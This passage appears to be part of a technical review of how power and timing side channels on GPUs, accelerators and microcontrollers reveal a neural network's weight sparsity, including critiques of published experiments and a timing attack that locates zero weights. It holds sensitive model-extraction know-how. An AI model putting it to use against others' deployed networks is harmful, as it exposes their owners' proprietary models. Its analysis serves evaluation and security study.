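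Suppose half the weights are zero and the nonzero weights have random bits. Going from one random value to another switches half the wires on average. Going from a random value to zero does too, because about half the bits in a random value are ones. The amount of switching therefore depends entirely on how the zeros are arranged.

| Order in which weights arrive | Wires that switch per cycle |
|---|---|
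| No zeros | 50% |
| Half zeros, alternating with nonzero weights | 50% |
| Half zeros, scattered at random | 37.5% |
| Half zeros, all in one long run | 25% |

Scattered zeros reduce switching in the weight wires by a fraction equal to the square of the sparsity, so the reduction is 9% at 30% sparsity, 25% at 50% and 49% at 70%. Light pruning should therefore be hard to detect on dense hardware. The calculation leaves out the activation wires, which keep switching, and the circuits inside the multiplier and adder, which have their own switching patterns.

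### Power measurements on the A100

The 67% difference in A100 power mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, by Bhalachandra and colleagues. They multiplied double-precision 16,384 × 16,384 matrices on an A100 rated at 400 watts. The card drew about 239 watts when every element of each matrix had the same value and about 398 watts when the elements were random. In the same comparison on a 64-core AMD server processor, random elements raised power by 19%, from 158 to 188 watts, and running time barely changed.

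Dividing the extra 159 watts by the GPU's speed gives about 8 picojoules per arithmetic operation, or 16 per MAC. Bhalachandra and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for the arithmetic circuits, because it includes some of the energy used by memory, caches and registers. The part of e_run that depends on the data can therefore be large. The 159-watt difference also conflicts with the assumption that only zeros matter, since neither matrix in this comparison was full of zeros.

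Bhalachandra and colleagues then filled half of both matrices with zeros and varied the arrangement. Power rose as the zeros and random values became more evenly mixed. With the finest mixture of rows or columns, the card drew as much power as with no zeros. When they replaced the random values in that pattern with a single repeated value, power stayed below about 75% of the card's rated power. They conclude that energy depends less on the values than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. They also infer that the GPU passes values through its circuits without holding them when one is zero, which would mean it has no zero-gating for this type of arithmetic.

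The result agrees with the alternating case in the table above, but the equal power readings are weak evidence that the zeros saved nothing, because the fully random matrices already drew 398 of the card's 400 watts. Two workloads that both push a card to its power limit draw the same power even if one needs less energy and finishes sooner.

Gregersen and colleagues avoided most of this problem. Their A100 was rated at 300 watts, and they used 2,048 × 2,048 matrices because larger ones consistently made the card slow down. They tested four number formats, averaged each result over ten sets of random matrices and read the power every 100 milliseconds. The values in the matrices changed the power by up to 38% but left the running time nearly unchanged, so an observer has to measure power when a dense GPU is running below its power limit.

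The drop in power measured after setting elements to zero probably overstates the effect of pruning. Both matrices contained zeros, so at 50% sparsity about three-quarters of the products involved a zero, whereas pruning sets only weights to zero. The drop also appeared on an H100 and a V100, and was weaker on an older Quadro RTX 6000.

Several changes that have nothing to do with pruning lowered the power too:

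- using only a small set of distinct values
- sorting the values by size
- setting the lowest or highest bits of every value to zero
- raising the average value, in the floating-point formats

Quantisation can have some of these effects because it reduces the number of distinct values and often drops the lowest bits. An observer comparing a quantised network with an unquantised one could mistake the difference for sparsity.

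Power readings also vary between individual cards. When the cloud provider moved the researchers to a different virtual machine, readings for the same test sometimes shifted by up to 10 watts. The researchers attribute this to manufacturing differences between GPUs. An outsider who calibrates on one card and measures another would have to allow for a shift of that size.

Adding zeros sometimes increased power, which complicates estimates of sparsity. When Gregersen and colleagues sorted both matrices and then set elements to zero, power in the floating-point formats rose at first, peaked at around 30–40% sparsity and then fell.

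Bit flips are a plausible explanation. Neighbouring values in a sorted matrix are similar, so few wires switch between them. A zero between two of them forces a large change both before and after it. Suppose that 20% of the wires switch between two neighbouring nonzero values and 50% switch between a nonzero value and a zero. As the number of scattered zeros increases, the average share of wires that switch rises from 20% to a peak of about 31% at 37.5% sparsity. It then falls to 20% at 75% sparsity and to zero when every value is zero. The 20% is a guess, but it and nearby percentages all put the peak in or near the range that Gregersen and colleagues measured.

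In this calculation, a matrix with no zeros and one that is 75% zeros cause the same amount of switching, so an observer could not tell them apart by power alone. Trained weights are not normally sorted, so the problem may be rare today. However, Gregersen and colleagues suggest saving power by rearranging a network's neurons, which can leave its output unchanged. If developers adopted that idea, more deployed networks would have partly sorted weights.

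The measurements fit the bit-flip hypothesis only loosely. Across all the experiments, power tended to be lower when the two numbers in each multiplication had more bits in common, and when the values contained fewer ones. Gregersen and colleagues say that neither trend is entirely consistent. Power on a dense GPU is not a simple function of the number of zeros, and no published formula converts one into the other.

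### When a GPU reaches its power cap

Many GPUs spend much of their time at the power cap, the limit at which the chip lowers its clock speed to stop drawing more power. This changes which measurement reveals the zeros. If average power stays at the cap, then

t ≈ E / P_cap

where E is the energy that the work takes and P_cap is the cap. A matrix multiplication that needs 10 joules takes 10 milliseconds on a GPU capped at 1,000 watts. If zeros reduce the energy to 9.5 joules, the power reading is still 1,000 watts but the multiplication finishes in 9.5 milliseconds.

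*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) builds a detailed version of this relation to help programmers write faster matrix multiplication code. Its model calculates total energy as the constant power multiplied by the running time, plus the energy of every hardware event, such as an arithmetic operation or the transfer of a byte along a particular path. An event's energy varies with the square of the supply voltage. The chip lowers its voltage along with its clock, so this energy depends on the clock speed. The model therefore searches for the clock speed at which average power equals the cap, then calculates the running time from it.

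For a chip with a single voltage supply, the condition can be written as

P₀ + v² × D × f / K = P_cap

D is the switching energy of the work at the highest clock speed, K is the number of cycles it takes, f is the clock speed, and v is the voltage as a fraction of its highest value. Suppose that zeros reduce D by 10%. If the voltage were the same at every speed, the clock could rise by 11% under the same power cap. If the voltage rose in proportion to the clock, each switching event would use more energy at higher speeds, so the clock could rise by only 3.6%. Liu and colleagues found that the voltage is nearly flat at low speeds and climbs steeply near the top. The speedup from a given number of zeros therefore depends on the chip's clock speed. An observer can't infer sparsity from running time without measurements from the same type of card at the same cap.

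Their own code shows how energy can matter more than cycles. On an NVIDIA B200 capped at 1,000 watts, one version of a large matrix multiplication took 0.6% more cycles than the best version in NVIDIA's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.19% faster. The saving came from moving less data, not from zeros. Data movement accounted for 17.9% of the energy in the default version, even though the GPU overlapped it with arithmetic and it added no time. The layer model should therefore include E_data even when memory never delays the calculation.

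Given measured event counts, the model predicted energy on the B200 with an average error of 0.69%. A model that assigned a fixed energy to each arithmetic operation had an average error of 5.89% and a worst case of 25.14%. But Liu and colleagues used normally distributed random inputs throughout, and the energy their model assigns to an event doesn't depend on the data. Applying the model to a pruned network would require new energy values for operations on zeros, which nobody seems to have published.

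When a chip would otherwise hit its power cap, zeros shorten running time, so more people could detect their effect. Gregersen and colleagues saw almost no change in running time because they kept their GPU below its limit. In the H800 tests described earlier, where random values pushed the card to its cap, zero-filled matrices ran 18% faster. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* reports speeds above 95% of the chip's theoretical maximum with zeros. A customer who can measure only response times could in principle detect such a difference, but would have to account for network delays, other users' jobs and the size of each request.

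Liu and colleagues note that programs rarely reach the power cap if they leave the matrix circuits partly idle. The cap also takes a few hundred milliseconds to apply after a B200 goes from idle to full load. During that time the chip can draw about 1,100 watts, and programs run 13–21% faster than they do later. An evaluator who compares a short run of one network with a long run of another could mistake this difference in speed for the effect of pruning.

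### Changing only the weights on a B300

The measurements closest to weight sparsity come from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, and they began with a benchmarking mistake. The researchers were comparing two ways of sending data between GPUs, and one seemed to make the matrix multiplications faster. However, one test had used normally distributed weights, while the other had used whatever values were already in memory. When both tests used the same weights, the advantage disappeared.

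To isolate the effect, they ran two types of multiplication on one NVIDIA B300 and changed only the values of the 16-bit weights. One was a grouped multiplication, in which the GPU multiplies eight batches of inputs by eight weight matrices. The other was a single large multiplication with the same amount of arithmetic. Each time below is the median of five runs.

| Weight values | Grouped | Single |
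|---|---|---|
| Random, normally distributed | 31.06 ms | 24.72 ms |
| Random, uniformly distributed | 31.68 ms | 25.83 ms |
| Random sign, same magnitude | 25.98 ms | 24.16 ms |
| Same value everywhere | 20.61 ms | 24.35 ms |
| All zeros | 18.90 ms | 19.42 ms |

The grouped multiplication took 39% less time with zeros than with normally distributed weights, 34% less with a constant and 16% less with random signs. The single multiplication took 21% less time with zeros but almost the same time with the constant.

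The researchers do not attribute these differences to any one cause. They ran the test once, with the cases in a fixed order, and did not record power, clock speed or temperature. They consider it plausible that similar values cause less switching, which lets a power-limited GPU run at a higher clock speed. Memory compression is another possibility, but they found no evidence that it was active. They do not interpret the result as zero-skipping. The grouped times support that caution, because a constant that the GPU cannot skip was nearly as fast as zeros.

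A separate stress test shows that power limits can slow this GPU. As the researchers increased the size of a grouped multiplication under a limit of about 1,100 watts, the median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz. Throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations per second, while the work done per clock cycle stayed nearly constant. The test varied the size of the matrices and not their values, so it doesn't show whether the power limit caused the differences in the table.

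Speeds calculated from the published times are further evidence that the GPU's power limit affected running time. Each multiplication takes about 35 trillion operations, so with normally distributed weights the grouped version ran at about 1,130 trillion operations per second and the single version at about 1,420 trillion. These speeds are close to the 1,170 and 1,410 trillion that the researchers measured for very large multiplications when the GPU was at its power limit. With zeros, both versions sped up to between 1,810 and 1,860 trillion, as one would expect if neither was still at the limit.

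Two details fit this explanation less well. First, each case lasted only 0.13 to 0.22 seconds including warm-up, and the B200's behaviour suggests that this may be too short for the cap to take full effect. Second, if less switching fully explained the result, a constant should have helped the single multiplication too. The two versions may feed weights to the arithmetic circuits in a different order, but the researchers kept no record detailed enough to check.

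For pruning, the main gap is that the test never used a mix of zero and nonzero weights. By the switching calculation above, scattered zeros in half the weights would remove only a quarter of the switching on the weight wires, so a pruned network should speed up far less than one whose weights are all zero. An evaluator could check this by repeating the test at 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity while recording power and clock speed. The nonzero weights should come from a real network, because a baseline of constant or uninitialised weights would repeat the mistake that led to the discovery.

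## Estimating the fraction of zero weights from a power trace

To estimate weight sparsity, an observer compares the target's power reading with readings from networks of known sparsity on a practice device. The gating chip from the previous section used 150 milliwatts at zero sparsity and 0.9 milliwatts less for each percentage point of sparsity. A reading of 114 milliwatts on that chip would suggest that 40% of the weights are zero. The method fails if the reading covers more than the layer in question, or if something other than zeros changed the power by a few milliwatts.

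### Probes and built-in sensors

An external probe usually measures the current through a shunt, a small resistor in the supply line. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, placed such a probe between a computer's power supply and its GPU and recorded 5,000 readings a second. Its current readings moved in steps of about 0.05 amps, or 0.6 watts at 12 volts, so a single reading could not reveal a smaller change.

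They used the meter to check nvidia-smi, the standard tool for reading the power sensors built into NVIDIA GPUs, on more than 70 cards. On the A100, nvidia-smi gives a new value every 100 milliseconds, but each value is an average over only 25 of them, so whatever the GPU does in the other 75 has no effect on the reading. One program that ran the same computation four times in 325 milliseconds produced readings anywhere from 80 to 200 watts.

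The gaps in the sensor's recording probably did little harm in the A100 tests by Gregersen and colleagues. The researchers repeated the same multiplication thousands of times, so the GPU was doing the same work during the gaps as when the sensor was recording.

If a network takes exactly 100 milliseconds per image, each reading covers the same quarter of the run, and zeros in layers that run outside that quarter don't affect it. When Yang and colleagues ran a test load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error in measured energy reached 30%. Inserting a 25-millisecond delay at four or eight points in the series of repetitions brought it below 5%, because the delays moved different parts of the load into the sensor's window. An evaluator can add such delays, but an outsider usually can't and must rely on the network's cycle drifting relative to the sensor's.

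### What averaging hides

If a layer runs for less time than the meter's averaging window, a drop in its power shrinks in proportion:

drop in the reading = drop in the layer's power × (layer time / window)

Even a 1-millisecond averaging window can be too long, because the reading for a shorter computation includes whatever came before it. *FinGraV* (Singhania, Aga and Ibrahim, 2024) measured matrix multiplications on AMD's MI300X GPU with an internal AMD logger that reports average power over the last millisecond. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the reading kept rising as the multiplication was repeated, even after the running time had settled, and the early reading could be off by as much as 80%. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, which took longer than the window, the error was about 20%.

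The table below applies the formula to the 1-millisecond layer on the hypothetical gating chip, where setting half the weights to zero lowered the power by 45 milliwatts. The averaging windows are those of real GPUs.

| Sensor | Averaging window | Drop in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X, internal logger | 1 ms | 45 mW |
| V100 | 10 ms | 4.5 mW |
| A100, or H100 with the "instant" option | 25 ms | 1.8 mW |
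| RTX 3090 with the "instant" option | 100 ms | 0.45 mW |
| H100, default option | 1 s | 0.045 mW |

The work that comes before a layer can also change its power reading. In the MI300X tests, the 2,048 × 2,048 multiplication gave a much lower reading after 40 matrix-vector multiplications, which mostly move data, and a higher one after larger matrix multiplications. An observer could therefore wrongly conclude that two identical layers differ in sparsity.

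Singhania and colleagues recommend the following procedure, which an evaluator could apply to a single layer:

1. Repeat the computation until it fills the averaging window, and at least four times.
2. Match the GPU's clock to the CPU's, so that each power reading belongs to a known point in the computation.
3. Start each run after a random delay, so that the readings fall at different points.
4. Discard runs whose running time differs from the most common one by more than 2–5%.
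5. Combine about 200 runs, or 400 if the computation takes less than 50 microseconds.

Fifty runs were enough to show the overall trend in one of their tests. On a chip that skips zeros, an evaluator should apply step 4 to each network separately, because discarding the fast runs from a mixed collection would remove the pruned networks.

### Finding the layers in a trace

Estimating the fraction of zero weights in each layer requires several power readings while that layer runs. The 115.6-million-MAC layer described earlier took 0.40 milliseconds on a 500 MHz chip, or 0.12 milliseconds if the chip skipped 70% of the MACs. A meter that takes 5,000 readings a second would take two readings in 0.40 milliseconds. Taking ten readings in 0.12 milliseconds would require a rate of about 83,000 a second.

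The observer must also know when each layer starts and ends. An evaluator who controls the software can have the device signal this, for example by switching the voltage on a spare pin. An outsider has to find the boundaries in the trace. According to Horváth and colleagues, different types of layer leave distinct patterns on less powerful processors, and an observer can count them. Counting them is often impossible on GPUs and FPGAs, which do many operations in parallel.

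Layer boundaries are not always visible, even on small processors. Méndez Real and Salvador describe an attack on microcontrollers by Batina and colleagues, who measured electromagnetic emissions instead of power. They could pick out individual multiplications and activation functions by eye in a small network, but in deeper networks they had to find the layer boundaries by statistical correlation.

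A small error in locating the boundary between layers noticeably affects the estimate. Suppose a layer with no zeros draws 150 milliwatts for 1 millisecond, followed by a layer with 50% zeros that draws 105 milliwatts for the same time. If the observer's window for the second layer starts and ends 0.1 milliseconds too early, the average power is 109.5 milliwatts, which gives an estimate of 45% zeros. On a chip that skips zeros, pruning one layer makes every later layer start sooner, so an observer can't reuse the boundaries from an unpruned practice network.

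An observer who can't separate the layers gets one estimate for the whole network, which reflects the share of MACs removed. Suppose a network has a convolutional layer of 10,000 weights, each used 20,000 times per image, and a fully connected layer of 1 million weights, each used once. If 90% of the weights in the fully connected layer are zero and none in the convolutional layer are, then 89% of the network's weights are zero. These weights account for only 0.45% of its MACs, so the network would look unpruned.

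### Other causes of a change in power

| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Zero activations, which vary with the input | Use the same inputs, in the same order, for every network |
| Temperature | Warm up the device until its power is steady, then alternate between the networks in random order |
| Clock speed and voltage | Lock the clock or record it with every reading |
| Other programs and components | Switch them off, or measure the device with the network stopped and subtract |
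| Differences between chips and between meters | Compare networks on one device with one meter, or calibrate on several practice devices |

Identical inputs only partly control for activation sparsity, because pruning changes the values that pass between layers. A pruned and an unpruned network can therefore have different shares of zero activations for the same image. Identical inputs do remove the differences between images, which can be considerable. In the microcontroller experiments by Sanjaya and Mishra, the traces contained information about the predicted class and the network's confidence in it.

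Suppose that half the weights and half the activations in a layer on the gating chip are zero, so the layer draws 82.5 milliwatts. An observer who underestimates activation sparsity by five points, at 45%, would overestimate weight sparsity by 4.5 points, at 54.5%. The observer can avoid this error in the first layer, where the activations are the input itself, if they can choose an input with no zeros.

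A hotter chip has a higher leakage current, so it draws more power for the same work. *Wattchmen* (2026) estimates the energy of GPU instructions from long steady-state measurements, which it describes as robust to changes such as cooling. Even with long measurements, a change in room temperature could look like a difference in sparsity if the evaluator runs all the tests of one network in the morning and all those of another in the afternoon. Alternating between the networks prevents this.

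Changes in clock speed are most likely at the start of a run. In the MI300X tests, the largest matrix multiplications initially drew so much power that the GPU lowered its clock. The power then fell before settling, so the first few readings differed from the rest.

Other components can mask the signal on small devices. In a power attack described by Méndez Real and Salvador, Maji and colleagues switched off the microcontroller's interrupt controllers, serial interface and data converters to make the network's operations easier to see. An evaluator can do the same, but an outsider measuring a product in normal use generally can't.

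### How many traces to record

Averaging over many traces reduces random noise. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell apart two versions of a network whose power differs by 2 milliwatts, which is about two percentage points of sparsity on the gating chip. Individual traces vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 10 milliwatts. The number of traces needed for each version is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ / δ)²

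where σ is the standard deviation and δ the difference to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.960 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Then

n = 2 × (1.960 + 1.282)² × (10 / 2)² ≈ 525.5

so the evaluator needs 526 traces of each version, or 1,052 in total. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 2,600 traces per version, whereas 26 would be enough for ten points.

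The formula assumes that noise is independent between traces. Traces recorded one after another often share slow changes, such as temperature drift. If the correlation between neighbouring traces is 0.5 and halves with each further trace, each trace adds only a third as much information as an independent one, and the evaluator needs about 1,580 traces of each version.

These numbers are small for side-channel attacks. Among the attacks that Méndez Real and Salvador review, one needed 45,000 measurements to confirm the correct value of a weight with high confidence, and another needed 100,000 traces to recover nine weights. Estimating a fraction takes fewer measurements because many zeros contribute to the same total.

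### Why averaging does not remove a fixed offset

Suppose the target draws 5 milliwatts more than the practice device for the same work. This offset is in every trace, so averaging more traces reduces the random error but leaves the offset unchanged. On the gating chip, the observer would underestimate the sparsity by 5.6 percentage points. With 526 traces, the random error in the average is only about 0.44 milliwatts, so the estimate would look precise even though it was wrong.

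This problem affects real GPUs. Gregersen and colleagues attributed the 10-watt shifts described earlier to differences between chips, so they ran all their main tests on the same machine. They also dropped the first 500 milliseconds of readings to allow for warm-up.

The sensors could also have caused such a shift. NVIDIA's documentation gives their accuracy as ±5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found an error proportional to the power, usually within about ±5%, which is ±15 watts for a card drawing 300 watts. The error differed even among cards of the same model. An external meter would avoid the built-in sensors' errors but would still register real differences between chips.

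On any one card, the readings were almost perfectly linear in the true power. Two networks can therefore be compared reliably on the same card, at least if each runs long enough for the reading to settle. The slope and offset of the line can differ between cards, and subtracting the idle power corrects the offset but not the slope.

An observer can cancel out the slope and starting point of the sensor's line by subtracting idle power and taking the ratio between layers. If one layer draws 60 watts above idle and another draws 40, the ratio is 1.5. Comparing this ratio with the one from an unpruned practice network could show that one layer was pruned more than the other, but not how heavily both were pruned. This method also assumes that the meter can separate the layers.

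### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Only one published experiment appears to have estimated the sparsity of a neural network from power readings. Xiang and colleagues ran well-known image-recognition networks on a Raspberry Pi, measured its voltage and current 400 times a second with an external data acquisition card, and multiplied the two to get the power.

The researchers fed each network the same set of images. In the example they show, AlexNet processed 24 images and the trace had 24 peaks. They cut off the low-power stretches at the start and end, which left roughly 5,200 readings, or 13 seconds. That is a little over 200 readings per image, which might have been enough to distinguish some of AlexNet's layers.

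For every group of five images, the method reduced the power trace to its mean, median and standard deviation. This discarded the order of the readings, so the method could only estimate the fraction of zero weights for the whole network.

The researchers fed the three numbers into a support vector machine, a standard method that learns boundaries between labelled classes of data. They trained it on a random four-fifths of the groups and tested it on the rest. With six architectures to choose from, it identified the right one 96.50% of the time. When they added three modified versions of each network, most with different final layers, accuracy fell slightly, to 95.17%.

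The sparsity test applied a "dropout scale" of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 to all convolutional and fully connected layers in four of the networks. The classifier then had to identify the setting, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives its accuracy for each network and setting, with an added row of averages.

| Network | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88% | 36% | 44% | 49% | 54.25% |
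| Inception-V3 | 94% | 86% | 76% | 75% | 82.75% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 84% | 65% | 87% | 84.00% |
| ResNet-101 | 100% | 64% | 88% | 86% | 84.50% |
| All four | 95.5% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 76.38% |

In a final test, the classifier had to identify both the network and the setting from 16 possible combinations. It was right 75.88% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. It identified the network correctly more than 95% of the time, so most of its errors confused settings of the same network.

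The power readings clearly differed between settings, but the classifier chose between four labels it had already seen for the same network. The experiment did not test whether the classifier could estimate an unfamiliar level of sparsity, such as 50%, or the sparsity of a network missing from the training data.

AlexNet's results were much weaker than the others. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the network's small size and low power use. They do not report the number of test groups, which makes the lowest scores hard to interpret. With 100 groups per setting, an accuracy of 36% would have a margin of error of about nine points and would be better than guessing. With 25 groups, the margin would be about 19 points, and the result could be due to chance.

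### What the classifier may have detected

The four "parameter sparsity" settings in Xiang and colleagues' results appear to give the fraction of parameters kept, although the paper defines sparsity as the proportion that are zero. Under that definition, a network with a sparsity of 1.0 would have no working weights. In the paper's power model, a coefficient of 1 stands for an unpruned layer, so a setting of 1.0 almost certainly means that nothing was removed. On this reading, 0.4 means that 60% of the parameters were removed.

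More seriously, the zeros may not have been in the weights at all. Dropout normally sets a new random selection of activations to zero at each training step, and developers switch it off when they use the trained network. The researchers write that they used dropout to produce different levels of parameter sparsity, but do not explain how it set weights to zero. If dropout worked in the usual way, the experiment varied activation sparsity and left every weight unchanged.

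Dropout also adds work because the processor has to draw random numbers and apply them to the activations. If the software skipped this step at a setting of 1.0, the unmodified network would have differed from the others in more than its zeros. The results are consistent with this, since the classifier identified the unmodified setting 95.5% of the time and the other three only 70% of the time on average.

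Part of that gap has a simpler explanation. If power falls steadily as zeros increase, the classifier can confuse the highest and lowest settings with only one neighbour each. That would make 1.0 and 0.4 the easiest to identify, and on average they were. It doesn't explain why 1.0 was so much easier than 0.4.

The hardware is another reason for doubt. A Raspberry Pi has a general-purpose Arm processor, and the researchers do not report using any hardware or software that skips zeros. They mention that some advanced AI chips do less work on pruned networks, but they did not test one.

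The nearest comparison is *Keyword Spotting System and Evaluation of Pruning and Quantization Methods* (Wang and Li, 2022), which measured the running time and power of a small speech-recognition network on an Arm Cortex-M7 microcontroller at different shares of zero weights. With ordinary code, the share of zeros hardly affected either.

This is probably because multiplication was a small part of the work. The network needed 476,576 MACs and took about 31 milliseconds at 216 MHz, or roughly 14 clock cycles per MAC. The processor must have spent many of those cycles loading values and running the program's loops, which it does for zero weights too. *Hardware-Aware DNN Compression via Diverse Pruning and Mixed-Precision Quantization* (2023) similarly notes that when zeros are scattered, multiplying by them uses much less energy in the arithmetic circuits, but the chip still has to fetch them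 from memory.

Wang and Li then added a test that skipped the calculation when a weight was zero. With the usual order of operations, this could slow the network down, because checking every weight interrupted the processor's work. The test helped only after they rearranged the loops so that one check covered all the calculations for a weight. Even then, the pruned network was faster only when more than 80% of the weights were zero, and its speed doubled only at 90%. Xiang and colleagues removed at most 60% of the weights.

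These measurements make it risky to assume that zero weights caused the differences on the Raspberry Pi. They do not refute the earlier result, because a Raspberry Pi has a more powerful processor and usually runs different software. Dense hardware can also use less power when it multiplies by zero, as the A100 experiments showed.

Running time may also have affected the result, even though it was not one of the three features. The AlexNet trace dips during the pauses between images. If a network finishes its calculations sooner and these pauses stay the same length, they make up a larger share of the trace and the mean power falls. The researchers do not report how long each setting took, so power and timing effects can't be separated.

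Finally, the random split made the test easier than a real attack. Groups recorded minutes apart share the same temperature, power supply and background programs, and the split put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. If the researchers recorded each setting in a separate session, the classifier could have learned to recognise the session instead of the sparsity. They don't mention a second device or any control of temperature or clock speed. An attacker would have to train the classifier on one device and use it on another, where a fixed offset could shift every reading towards the wrong label.

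### Later work

No one appears to have replicated the sparsity results or published later work that estimates a network's weight sparsity from its power use. Nobody has reported a failed attempt either, so this is only a gap in the evidence.

The results on architecture have much better support. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used electromagnetic emissions to distinguish 15 image-recognition networks on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* reports success rates of up to 96.7% on the same type of device when the target was among the known models, and 87.5% when it might not be. On larger GPUs, *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings to identify the family and dimensions of transformers, the type of network behind most language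 models. Architectures differ in the number, type and size of their layers, which changes power and timing far more than a moderate number of zeros would on ordinary hardware.

*Guess My Weight* (2026) concerns the values of individual weights rather than the fraction that are zero. In *SparseLeakyNets*, Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan (2024) attacked networks that take advantage of zeros, but they used timing instead of power. Sanjaya and Mishra list architectures, weights and private inputs as the targets of earlier power attacks and do not mention sparsity.

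The closest later evidence comes from *Double Strike* (2026), which attacks MACPruning, a countermeasure that randomly skips some of the less important MACs to make weights harder to recover. Each skip shifted the later operations in the trace, so traces with and without the skip no longer lined up. This suggests that a fast probe could detect when software skips a MAC, but *Double Strike* did not use these shifts to count zeros.

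Reviews can make the evidence look stronger or broader than it is. Méndez Real and Salvador describe the Raspberry Pi networks as pruned, list three settings instead of four, and attribute the accuracy of about 76% to AlexNet, although it was the result for all 16 classes. Horváth and colleagues classify the work only as a way to choose between known architectures and do not list sparsity among its results.

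### An experiment that would settle the question

A better version of the Raspberry Pi experiment would need little extra equipment.

1. Prune the weights of a trained network to several levels between 0% and 90%, retrain it to recover its accuracy, and count the zeros in the stored file. Switch dropout off.
2. Make a control copy of each network in which small nonzero values replace the zeros. Check that the software runs the same operations for both versions.
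3. Lock the clock, use the same images throughout, and alternate between the networks in random order over several days. Record running time and temperature along with power.
4. Train the estimator on some days, devices and sparsity levels, and test it on others.
5. Report the error in percentage points of sparsity, separately for power and for running time.

The most important comparison is between each pruned network and its control copy. The two have nearly the same weights and activations, and differ mainly in whether the removed weights are exactly zero. If the estimator works equally well on both, it is responding to something else that changed during pruning. If it works only on the networks with exact zeros, the device leaks its weight sparsity, and the separate results for power and running time would show whether the leak comes through one or both.

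## Finding which individual weights are zero

Estimating the fraction of zero weights doesn't reveal where the zeros are. A power reading is the combined power use of all the multipliers running at that moment, so moving a zero from one position to another usually has little effect on the reading. To locate the zeros, an observer needs inputs that make the reading depend on only some of the weights.

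### Separating weights with chosen inputs

Suppose one output has the weights 3, 0, −2 and 0, and the chip gates or skips a multiplication when either number is zero. With four nonzero inputs, the chip carries out two multiplications. The observer can work out that two weights are zero, but not which two, since there are six possible pairs. The observer can test each weight in turn by setting every input except that weight's to zero.

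| Inputs | Multiplications carried out | Weight tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | First: nonzero |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Second: zero |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Third: nonzero |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Fourth: zero |

These four measurements give the mask 1010. They don't give the values, because 3 and −2 each cost one multiplication.

The method works only if the amount of work depends on both the weight and the activation. A chip that checks only the weights would do two multiplications for every row of the table, and a chip that checks only the activations would do one. An accelerator that skips zero weights but not zero activations could therefore reveal the fraction of weights that are zero through its running time, but not their positions by this method. On dense hardware the difference is probably small. The wires that carry the input switch whatever the weight is, but the product stays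 at zero if the weight is zero.

Real layers also use each input many times. In a fully connected layer with 64 outputs, a single nonzero input is multiplied by 64 weights, one for each output. The power reading then shows how many of those 64 weights are nonzero, which is more detailed than one fraction for the whole layer but doesn't show which weights are zero. To separate the 64 weights, the observer would need either a chip that processes them one after another and a probe fast enough to measure each step, or an electromagnetic probe that picks up only part of the chip.

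An attacker who chooses the network's inputs directly controls only the inputs to the first layer, because each later layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), the attacker is expected to recover the earlier layers first and use them to calculate the next layer's inputs, so any mistake carries forward.

### Timing 64 weights on Intel AMX

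*THOR*, a timing attack by Dizani and colleagues, is the most direct evidence that an observer can locate zero weights. The victim was a program running a single-layer network on AMX. The attacker, an ordinary user's program on the same server, could send the victim any inputs and time the responses, but could not read its memory. The attack did not use the network's outputs, so hiding or rounding them would not have prevented it.

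The attack relies on the timing difference described earlier, in which 1,000 AMX multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros and 39,000 with all zeros. It requires only that multiplying a nonzero input take longer when the weight is nonzero than when it is zero, so it does not depend on the disputed claim that AMX skips zeros.

Changing one input at a time would barely alter the response time, so Dizani and colleagues changed many at once. In each trial they timed a random pattern of zero and nonzero inputs, then timed the same pattern with the zeros and nonzeros swapped. If the two times differed by more than a set threshold, they kept the slower pattern. They then counted how often each input was zero and nonzero in the patterns they kept. The two counts should be about equal if the input's weight is zero, while the nonzero count should be higher if the weight is nonzero.

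With the weights 3, 0, −2 and 0, the 16 input patterns form eight pairs. In four of the pairs, both patterns need one multiplication, so the attacker discards them. In the other four, one pattern needs two multiplications and its inverse needs none. In the slower pattern, the first and third inputs are always nonzero, while the second and fourth are nonzero half the time.

The contrast weakens as the number of weights grows. If 32 of 64 weights are nonzero and the attacker keeps every pair that differs, the input to a nonzero weight is nonzero only about 1.4 times as often as it is zero, even with perfect timing. For an output with 4,096 weights, half of them nonzero, the ratio is about 1.04, and the attacker would need roughly 70 times as many pairs to be equally sure of each weight. A higher threshold would increase the contrast but discard more measurements.

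After five minutes, the attack had correctly classified 60% of the 64 weights as zero or nonzero. If half of the weights were zero, guessing would get 50% right. After 50 minutes, it had classified all 64 correctly, a rate of 76.8 weights per hour. At that rate, classifying the 36,864 weights of the convolutional layer in the earlier example would take 20 days, even if the attack worked on such a layer and did not slow down with its size.

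The task was easier than it would be against a typical service, partly because the network had only one layer, so the attacker controlled every number that was multiplied by a weight. In a deeper network, changing the input also changes which activations are zero in later layers, which would alter the response time too. The attacker was also on the same machine. At 2 GHz, the gap between no zeros and all zeros in the 1,000-multiplication test is about 8 microseconds, and variations in network delay could easily hide this from a remote customer.

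The timing difference depends on AMX having recently been idle, so a server that handles requests continuously might keep the unit active enough to hide it. A lightly used server would be more exposed.

### Zero weights in correlation power analysis

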